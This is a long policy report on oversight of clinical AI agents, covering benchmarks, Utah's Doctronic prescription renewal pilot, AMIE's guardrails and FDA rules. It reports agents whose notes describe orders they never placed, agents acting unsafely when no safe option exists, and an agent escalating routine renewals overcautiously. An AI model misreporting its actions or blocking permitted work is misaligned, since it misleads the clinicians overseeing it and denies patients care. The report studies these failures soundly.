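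Recovering from errors lowers the risk. If the agent, or software around it, repaired 80% of errors before they mattered, the effective error rate would fall to 0.2% per step and the chance of a faulty task from 18% to about 4%. But an agent that keeps going after a fault can do more damage. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) describes tests in which an agent's tools failed during partly synthetic clinical tasks. On one set of tasks, a method meant to improve recovery raised the success rate of Ministral, an open-weight model, by 23 percentage points. But among the runs that required an action, the number ending in an unsafe state rose from 172 to 307 out of 504, which a hospital looking only at the success rate would have missed.

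### How well agents work in patient records

*MedAgentBench* (2025) introduced a test of 300 clinician-written tasks in a simulated record system with 100 patients. The best model at the time, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. By July 2026, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cura 1T* scores of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 89.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.0% for their own company's model. The model they started from still failed mainly by choosing the right action but sending the record system a badly formed order, such as one missing a required field.

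These scores are weak evidence about prescribing. According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only three of the original tasks require a medication order, and the test server acknowledges orders without saving them. Most of the tasks also involve a single step, such as looking up one lab value.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each task takes 27 tool calls on average. The agent has to find the relevant data, decide what to do, place the orders and write up the plan, and it passes only if it meets every checkpoint. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 came next with 31.7%.

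GPT-5.5's scores on MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench show how errors add up over a long task. If it succeeded at single tasks 89.4% of the time, it would get seven in a row right about 46% of the time (0.894^7), and PhysicianBench tasks average 6.7 checkpoints. This is close to its actual PhysicianBench score, though partly by luck, since the checkpoints are often harder than MedAgentBench tasks and aren't independent. Still, the calculation helps explain how a model can do well on MedAgentBench and fail more than half of PhysicianBench.

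GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 28% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 10%, so the model was reliable on some tasks and nearly always failed others. A hospital could give an agent only the kinds of task it completes consistently, but it would have to identify them in advance and test each task repeatedly. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) found that agents built on two small open-weight models could issue different orders for the same patient when run again, though stronger models might not.

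GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning more often than they reached a plainly wrong conclusion, which was rare. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct action in the note but never placed the order. A nurse who read only the note would think, for example, that a blood test was booked when it had never been ordered. People checking an agent's work should therefore look at the orders in the record and not rely on the agent's account of what it did.

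GPT-5.5 has since been replaced, and its successors would probably do much better. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks that involved answering complex questions from records, but only four of eight that involved finding errors in the records. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks on building predictive models, but no agent passed more than three of the ten involving CT scans. These tasks test analysis more than treatment, so they can't show whether the newest agents can safely change a patient's dose.

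### Matching the stop to the action

Three properties of an action help to decide where someone should be able to stop it: whether anyone can undo it, how much harm it could do, and how soon it takes effect. For the diuretic agent, the result might look like this:

| What the agent is about to do | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Time until effect | Intervention point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
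| Book a routine blood test | Yes | Minor | Days | Review afterwards |
| Send a new prescription to the pharmacy | Until the patient takes the drug | Moderate | Hours | Delay during which a nurse can cancel |
| Tell the patient to double her dose tonight | No, once she has taken it | Serious | Minutes to hours | Approval beforehand |
| Set a dose above the cardiologist's maximum | No, once she has taken it | Severe | Hours | Hard limit in separate software |
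| Reply to a patient with new chest pain | No, lost time is gone | Severe | Minutes | Immediate escalation |

If the nurse is busy, an agent that needs approval waits, but one that only has to allow time for someone to cancel goes ahead. A delay therefore protects patients only if somebody is watching, and a two-hour window that opens at 2 a.m. may give nobody a chance to act. The hospital could fix this by counting only staffed hours toward the window.

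A *hard limit* is a rule that the agent can't break because separate software enforces it. Hard limits can restrict an agent's access. For example, an agent that manages diuretics doesn't need permission to change blood thinners, so a record system can withhold that permission. This protects against errors nobody predicted involving drugs the agent isn't allowed to change.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards takes the least staff time and is the easiest option to misuse. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts it only when staff can easily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve individually, and the hospital has a reliable way to spot unusual ones before they cause harm. The guide would also have a clinician approve every clinical order and every change to a medication list. It calls these categories illustrative, and they seem too broad, since they treat a routine blood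 test the same as a doubled diuretic dose. If clinicians have to approve hundreds of harmless orders, they will have less time to check the dangerous ones.

None of these intervention points works well for actions that are dangerous, irreversible and too urgent to delay, such as giving clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. An agent could page a doctor and have the scan, blood results and a draft order ready when the doctor arrives, but the hospital still needs a doctor on call.

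The FDA hasn't decided how to oversee agents. As Covington notes, the agency asks in its August 2026 discussion paper whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight, but it doesn't propose a separate framework for them.

### A dose change from request to pharmacy

For the woman with heart failure, a careful version of the whole process could run as follows:

1. Her scale shows a gain of two kilograms in four days, and she writes that her ankles are swollen. The agent asks whether anyone else used the scale, which painkillers she takes and whether she is short of breath. If she is breathless at rest, it gets a nurse immediately.
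2. The agent reads her record. Separate software blocks any increase unless her kidney and potassium results are recent.
3. The agent proposes 80 mg, and the same software compares this with the maximum her cardiologist has set.
4. A nurse sees the proposal next to the weights, her answers and the blood results, and approves, changes or refuses it.
5. Just before the prescription goes out, the software checks for new information. A potassium result that arrived after the nurse looked could make the approved dose unsafe.
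6. The agent cancels the old prescription and sends the new one. The software then confirms with the pharmacy that exactly one furosemide prescription is active.
7. The pharmacist can question the dose, and the nurse can cancel it until she collects the tablets.
8. The agent books a blood test and alerts the nurse if there is no result after a week.

The last few safeguards have a gap, because she already has 40 mg tablets at home. If the agent messages her to take two, she can do so that evening, whatever happens at the pharmacy. A message about a drug she already has should therefore wait for the nurse's approval and the last check for new results. A designer might easily put the strictest check on the prescription instead, because the message looks like mere communication. If the drug is new, she has to collect it, so the pharmacist gives some protection even if the message goes out early.

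If the hospital came to trust the agent with more autonomy, it might replace the nurse's approval with a delay during which the nurse could stop the action. The other checks would matter more then, because the nurse would not see every case before the agent acted.

### UpDoc's fixed dosing rules

UpDoc, one of the companies building a heart failure agent for ADVOCATE, already has a product for people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses to an app by typing, chatting or speaking. The software replies with the next insulin dose.

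The FDA (2025) cleared the product on 23 December 2025 (K253281) through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Here that device was d-Nav, which also calculates insulin doses. The clearance covers a prescription-only "drug dose calculator" for adults with type 2 diabetes. The summary lists tests of the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but no clinical testing.

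A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The software calculates doses "based solely on" this plan, so the conversation can supply the readings but can't choose the treatment. Several other limits apply:

- By default, a single adjustment can't exceed 20% in either direction, though the clinician can change this.
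- Increases can happen every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Decreases can happen daily, but repeated ones trigger a clinician's review.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The 20% limit isn't enough by itself. Four 20% increases in a row, one every three days, would more than double the dose in nine days (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07). The clinician's maximum dose prevents this steady climb. Limits on an agent generally need to cover the total change as well as each step.

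It is less clear whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI product. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that it had clearance for the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, and the law firm McGuireWoods connected the announcement to the December letter. But in September a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The clearance documents describe voice and chat input and a component called the UpDoc Agent, but don't mention a language model. Most likely, the FDA cleared a dose calculator with a conversational way of entering data, and UpDoc is describing the technology that runs the conversation.

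The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later changes under UpDoc's agreed plan to keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same readings always produce the same dose. The clearance therefore isn't evidence that the FDA considers a language model safe to choose doses.

When software applies fixed rules to what a patient says, the main question becomes whether it extracts the right facts, as Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out. If a patient says "one-fifteen, no, two-fifteen" and the app records 115, the calculator will follow its rules and still give the wrong dose. The symptom lock has the same weakness. A patient who mentions feeling "a bit shaky" may have low blood sugar, but the lock can't work if the app records no symptoms. Reading the recorded facts back to the patient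 before calculating would catch some of these errors.

In UpDoc's heart failure agent, rules will check proposed actions, according to ARPA-H. This suggests that the model will make the proposals, which would give it more freedom than in the insulin product, where rules calculate a single dose from the patient's readings. Rules that check proposals can allow a poor choice if it falls within their limits, such as raising a diuretic to a permitted dose when the patient needed an examination.

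### Google's guardrailed AMIE

AMIE is Google's research system for diagnostic conversations with patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that takes a patient's history but holds back any diagnosis or treatment advice until a physician approves it. Because the physician doesn't have to follow the conversation live, one physician can later review cases from several conversations.

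The system, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, has three agents. A dialogue agent asks about the problem, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks further questions to narrow the list, and gives the patient a summary to correct. A guardrail agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, with up to three attempts. A third agent then writes a note and a draft message to the patient. The physician sees these beside the full transcript and can edit them, send the message, or arrange a follow-up consultation instead.

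The researchers ran 60 simulated cases with trained actors. For comparison, 20 less experienced primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled the same cases under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the results without knowing who or what had taken the history.

| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
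|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Cases where the reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |

Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't reproduce normal practice. It probably underestimates how well clinicians perform, because few of them would have been used to taking a history by text while refusing to answer the patient's questions.

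The guardrail let advice through in one conversation in ten because it is a language model that has to recognise advice in every phrasing. This makes it less strict than a hard limit such as UpDoc's maximum dose. The physician's approval is also stricter than the guardrail, since the software can't send the final message without it.

The physicians' approval often added little. Their edits did not improve the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, and made it worse in 21.7%. Independent evaluators approved of the physician's decision in only half of AMIE's cases. Like the reviewers in studies of automation bias, these physicians could reliably stop a message but were much less reliable at judging which messages to stop or how to fix them.

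Reviewing the case later also doesn't help a patient who needs care during the conversation. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians did. If it fails to ask about chest pain, or the patient mentions it and nobody reads the transcript until the afternoon, the physician's approval comes too late. A system that relies on later review needs a separate way to interrupt the conversation and get help.

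In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a physician watched every chat and could stop it. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a later version of AMIE before urgent care appointments. The physician had instructions to step in if there was immediate concern about harm to anyone, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the chats had to be stopped. By the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%, and staff had already excluded emergencies and mental health problems. Watching every conversation also takes a physician's whole attention, so it suits an early trial better than routine use.

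### When an agent should hand over

Escalation, the remaining intervention point, depends on the agent or the software around it detecting that a case needs a person. It can fail because the system hands over too few or too many cases, or leaves out what the person needs to know.

#### Too few handovers

Agents seem to be worse at stopping than at choosing a safe option when there is one. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested how agents act under risk. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user wanted, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when there wasn't. All 20 models tested acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way. The test was not specifically clinical, so the rates may not carry over to medicine, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer current. But the result is a reason not to rely only on an agent's own judgment about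 when to stop.

In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), frontier agents passed 97% to 99% of ordinary conversations on clinical safety. At that rate, a service with 1,000 conversations a day would have 10 to 30 failures daily. Agents differed most on triage, which is deciding how urgently someone needs care. The faults included leaving out crisis resources and, mostly in one weaker agent, telling patients to stop methotrexate or pause metformin without advising them to check with a clinician.

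Rules in separate software can force a handover for known dangers, such as breathlessness at rest or low potassium. UpDoc's symptom lock is a good model for cases nobody anticipated. Any symptom outside the plan stops the dosing, so the system doesn't have to recognise which unfamiliar symptoms are serious.

#### Too many handovers

An agent can avoid most dangerous mistakes by handing nearly every case to a person, but then it saves little work. Suppose the diuretic agent considers 400 dose changes each working day and a nurse needs ten minutes to review each case it escalates. If it escalates 5% of them, the reviews take a little over three hours a day. If it escalates 30%, they take 20 hours a day, which is full-time work for two and a half nurses. If the clinic has only one nurse, urgent cases will wait behind trivial ones.

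The study of tool failures illustrates the trade-off between safety and completing tasks. On one set of tasks, the model Qwen3.5 left 12 of 435 runs in an unsafe state without the recovery method and none with it. But even when no tools failed, adding the method reduced the number of tasks the model completed from 125 to 69 of 138, and someone would have to do the rest. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper would likewise count sending every patient to the emergency department as a harm.

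Escalation rates, including those from pilots such as Utah's, can't show on their own whether an agent is escalating the right cases. An agent that escalates 10% of cases could still miss half of the dangerous ones and hand over harmless ones instead. To check, a hospital can have clinicians review the cases the agent handed over and some of those it kept.

#### Handovers without context

If the message is only "patient needs review", the nurse has to start again. A useful handover for the woman with heart failure would state that she gained two kilograms in four days, takes ibuprofen and isn't breathless. It would also state that the agent stopped because of the ibuprofen and that she is still on 40 mg. It should link to her own words, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Guardrailed AMIE's screen shows the transcript beside the note, though the system's longer notes made its cases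 slightly slower to review than the clinicians' cases.

The nurse also needs to know what the agent has already done. If the agent cancels the old prescription and then stops before sending the new one, the patient may run out of furosemide while everyone assumes someone else is handling it. The agent should therefore prepare the new prescription before cancelling the old one, and the software should either complete the exchange or restore the original prescription before handing over.

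Finally, someone has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Leaving her on 40 mg carries its own risk, because the fluid could keep building up all weekend. Under a better rule, the agent would pass the case to an on-call clinician after a set time. It would also tell the patient that nobody has reviewed her dose yet and explain which symptoms mean she should call an ambulance.

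## What the Utah prescription renewal pilot shows

Utah is testing staged autonomy on real patients. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a telehealth company, start using an AI agent to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians check every renewal at first. If the results are good enough, the agent will send renewals to pharmacies by itself, and physicians will check only a sample.

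To study a new use of AI, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company. The office and the division that licenses Utah's doctors did this for Doctronic. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a 12-month agreement that the parties signed in October 2025.

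### How the agent handles a renewal

Suppose the woman with heart failure is running out of furosemide, which is on Doctronic's list of eligible drugs. Her request would go like this:

1. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.
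3. The agent looks her up in Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If her cardiologist has since raised the dose to 80 mg, the newer prescription should appear there, and a physician takes over.
4. The agent asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses, blood tests and everything else she takes.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

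The fourth step gives her a chance to mention the ibuprofen, which Surescripts wouldn't show because she buys it without a prescription. Here the agent may do better than a clinician who clears a queue of renewals without speaking to anyone.

The agent can't start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, including antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injectables. The agent has to escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when the information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

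### Three stages of review

Schedule B of the agreement, which contains Doctronic's proposal and safety protocol, sets out the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

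Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes stage two as a check of 10% of cases, but Schedule B requires physicians to review every case in that stage.

The third stage would find common faults but miss many rare ones. If the agent handled 2,000 renewals a month and 0.5% were unsafe, there would be ten unsafe renewals, and a random 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including at least one. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation, so catching rare faults would depend largely on how well that model works.

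Schedule B lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the agent and how often pharmacists ask for a physician, but sets no pass mark for any of these. It also includes the agent's approval rate as a benchmark, which is an odd measure of safety because an agent could raise it by being less careful.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes the state's data sheet, gives the same main percentages as Fierce Healthcare. Neither reports how many cases they come from, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

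| What the agent did | What the physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | Agreed (91%) | 655 |
| | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Escalated to a physician (28%) | Escalation was appropriate (69%) | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

Physicians agreed with about 85% of the agent's decisions, counting both approvals and escalations. Where they disagreed about escalations, the agent had mostly been too cautious. The state welcomed the overcaution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The agent would then approve some requests that it now rightly escalates, unless it also became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The results so far would also be for the earlier version of the agent.

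A higher figure, 97%, is also cited. It is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. Counting this way raises the figure. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals independently, at least one would approve 99% of them, but both would approve only 83%. Nobody could object to a renewal the first physician had wrongly approved, because the second never saw it. The more useful number is the remaining 3%, or about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals, which neither physician approved.

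Doctronic's proposal also cites a figure of 99.2%, which is how often the AI's treatment plan matched a clinician's in a study of 500 urgent-care visits. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The figure has little bearing on whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the agent found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. This gap matters because the case for the pilot is mostly about access, and the agent can't do much about a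 shortage of physicians if every renewal needs one.

### What agreement can prove

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. If true, this is a substantial result, since patients already accept that a renewal may depend on which doctor is on duty. But the slides don't give the rate or explain how the state measured it. The published results mention a second physician only for cases the first had questioned, and in those cases the two mostly disagreed.

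The kinds of error can also differ even when the rates of agreement are equal. Two careful physicians might disagree about whether an eight-month-old blood test is recent enough, while the agent might occasionally renew a drug that a specialist had stopped.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the medical board in June that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe". It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence from representative patients, including evidence on whether the agent misses important problems or wrongly approves or refuses renewals. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

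The college is right about agreement, mainly because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask the woman with heart failure about painkillers, the physician would see none in her history and approve the furosemide. Both would be wrong, and the agreement rate would go up. To find this kind of error, someone has to question the patient again or test the agent with an actor playing a patient.

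The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they checked recommendations the agent had already made. This matters even if they acted in good faith, because physicians with no stake in a product also tend to accept its advice.

A high agreement rate is also easy to reach when most requests are safe. If 1% of requests were unsafe to renew, software that approved every request would agree with perfect reviewers 99% of the time. The important measure is the share of unsafe requests the agent catches, and we can infer almost nothing about it from an overall agreement rate.

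The number of patients also limits what the stages can show. If physicians found no unsafe renewals among the first 250 patients, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, the limit would be 0.24%. These limits assume that reviewers recognise every unsafe renewal. If they missed two-thirds, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did with flawed replies, the limits would be 3.6% and 0.72%.

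A lack of reported harm doesn't reduce this uncertainty much. Doctronic has to report harm from a renewal only if it learns of the harm, and a patient who goes to hospital with kidney damage two months later may not think to tell the company.

The results support the more modest conclusion that the agent can collect a history physicians usually find sufficient and that it doesn't approve every request. That is a good reason to continue stage one, but weak evidence for ending it.

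### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had found out about the agreement only after the system went live, although Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

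The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also objected that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board only advises the department, so it couldn't stop the pilot on its own.

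Physician review was a fair answer to the claim that patients were in danger that April, but not to the board's more basic objection about the later stages, when the agent would renew a drug before any physician had looked at the case. The state promised not to start stage two until the agent had shown "consistent safety" in stage one, and invited the board to study the agreement and escalation rates. Those rates alone aren't enough to resolve that objection.

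The two sides have since set up a joint working group, which also discusses new proposals.

### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the agent renews drugs without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but not reliably blood results, new diagnoses, or a specialist's note that the patient should stop a drug whose prescription is still active.

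In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office considered three options: requiring patients to give access to the record or have a free telehealth visit before any renewal, encouraging them to do one or the other, or changing nothing. It recommended encouraging them. On the first or second visit, the agent would ask for access to the record or offer a telehealth appointment, and a patient who declined both could still get the renewal after giving a reason.

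Its main argument was that other renewals often happen without a full record. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they don't know, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

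The office conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledged that past records matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

The office nevertheless thought that requiring records would add little safety, because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes furosemide, spironolactone, metformin and levothyroxine. Doctors normally monitor patients on all four with blood tests, and the memo mentions kidney tests for people on metformin. The office also relied on physicians reviewing every renewal in stage one, but that review ends just when the agent would most need the records.

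For the woman with heart failure, the record would show whether her kidneys had worsened since the last prescription, but not the ibuprofen, because the scribe left that out of her note. So a good renewal system needs both the record and the conversation with the patient.

The memo also proposed tighter rules for some drugs:

- **Flecainide**, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list.
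- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent blood clots, would require questions about bleeding, recent procedures and painkillers such as ibuprofen before each refill. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current blood results and regular physician visits.
- **Prednisone**, a steroid, would require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that for long-term users. The agent could not renew short courses by itself.
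- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These rules are sensible and work like the hard limits described earlier. But the memo didn't propose the same blood test for furosemide, which can also disrupt a patient's potassium levels and kidney function.

### What has changed, and what the FDA has done

The state's slides list improvements to the pilot, including better access to records, clearer procedures for certain drugs and new liability terms. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that Doctronic can no longer renew flecainide or butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

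They also describe a more important change. Under the original plan, the whole list could move to stage two after 250 cases, little more than one per drug. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, stage one will need 2,250 prescriptions. That is a real improvement, but the cardiovascular class alone has about 40 drugs, and it could advance after 250 prescriptions that are mostly for statins and common blood pressure pills, with hardly any for furosemide.

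Utah can waive only its own rules. Under the agreement, federal law still applies, and Doctronic has to obtain any federal permission it needs. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. That doesn't mean the FDA has found the agent safe, and Utah appears to be the only regulator that has reviewed it.

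### Where the pilot stands in late 2026

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in stage one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agent had therefore not renewed any prescriptions on its own, and the pilot had produced no evidence about how autonomous renewal works. The 12-month agreement was due to end in October 2026. The office can extend it up to twice, by a year each time, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* don't mention a decision to do so.

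The state has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. The evaluation could settle whether the company's physicians were too lenient, but the evaluators would have to do more than reread the same cases to show whether the agent takes a good history.

The office had also already let Legion Health renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. In October it approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy. Nolla Health will treat acne with the first agent in Utah that can start a patient on a drug, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

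| Pilot | What the agent may do | Review in stage one | Agreement needed for stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | One physician, with a second if the first has doubts | No figure in Schedule B |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines | A physician, for the first 250 requests | Over 98% |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels | Two independent physicians | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

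Doctronic's 91% would fail both of the other tests, but a high pass mark doesn't necessarily make a test strict. Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. If two careful physicians differ on about one renewal in eleven, as the state's claim about Doctronic suggests, Legion could pass only if its cases were much easier or its reviewers gave the agent the benefit of the doubt. The reviewing physicians may well do that, since their employer needs 98% agreement.

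Nolla's second condition is better because an outsider can check, without relying on anyone's clinical opinion, whether the agent missed a hard stop. A hard stop is a fixed reason to refuse or escalate, such as pregnancy or severe acne. Nolla also has to report any severe harm within 24 hours and return to full physician review, which gives the state a clear rule for moving an agent back a stage.

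New proposals will also have to pass outside review. Utah News Dispatch reported in *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that the office had signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back. The state will need the help, because there are about 40 new proposals, according to its slides.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who sits on the state's advisory group, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor wins approval for a modest tool and then makes large changes to it. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown that the agent is safe. It has also talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's.

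## How the law treats human review

Utah's requirement that physicians check Doctronic's renewals came from an agreement with that one company. Most clinical AI falls under general laws, and several of these are less strict when a human reviews the AI's output. For example, a product may be exempt from device regulation, or a clinic may not have to tell patients that AI wrote a message. Hardly any of these laws require evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

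### The US test for decision support

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition. One exclusion covers software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four conditions:

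1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from lab tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

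The last condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a product can meet it even if busy clinicians never look at the basis for its recommendations.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its reading of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance. It recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed the algorithm and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the patient. For the woman with heart failure, a tool that lists treatment options might show her blood results, name the guideline it follows and point out that her last potassium test is missing.

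The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their design allows independent review. It doesn't specify the cases, and it doesn't recommend measuring how often professionals notice a wrong recommendation.

The agency takes automation bias seriously when time is short. It reasons that a clinician who has to act urgently can't weigh other information, so software for time-critical decisions fails the independent-review condition. But bad advice also misled some physicians in Qazi's trial, who weren't rushed, and some in Chanda's, who could open the system's sources. Being able to review the basis of a recommendation evidently doesn't ensure independent judgment.

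#### One recommendation instead of a list

The most important change from the 2022 guidance is that the FDA now says it won't enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency still considers that such software fails the condition on supporting a professional, because it gives a specific directive, but the software must meet every other condition. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that a professional should review, revise and finalise.

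The guidance gives examples of this policy but no general test for when only one option is appropriate. In practice, the company will presumably make that judgment first. The change also relies more on the reviewer, because a clinician who sees one option has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

#### Where the FDA draws the line

Small differences can change a product's regulatory status. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA enforcement, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA has not explained how soon a predicted event must be for enforcement to apply, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

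The FDA regulates several kinds of predictive tools as medical devices. Its examples include software that raises an alarm for sepsis, and software that uses a heart failure patient's daily heart rate, blood pressure or wearable data to predict a hospital stay. AI scribes mostly face no device review, although their errors are harder for a hospital to measure.

### Why a scribe escapes and an agent may not

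Congress also excluded software for the administrative support of a health facility, such as billing and appointment scheduling, according to the FDA's *Step 2*. The FDA gave help with clinical documentation as an example of an administrative function in its 2024 discussion paper. Another exclusion covers software that stores, transfers or displays patient records. One condition, according to the FDA, is that health professionals or people they supervise created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records.

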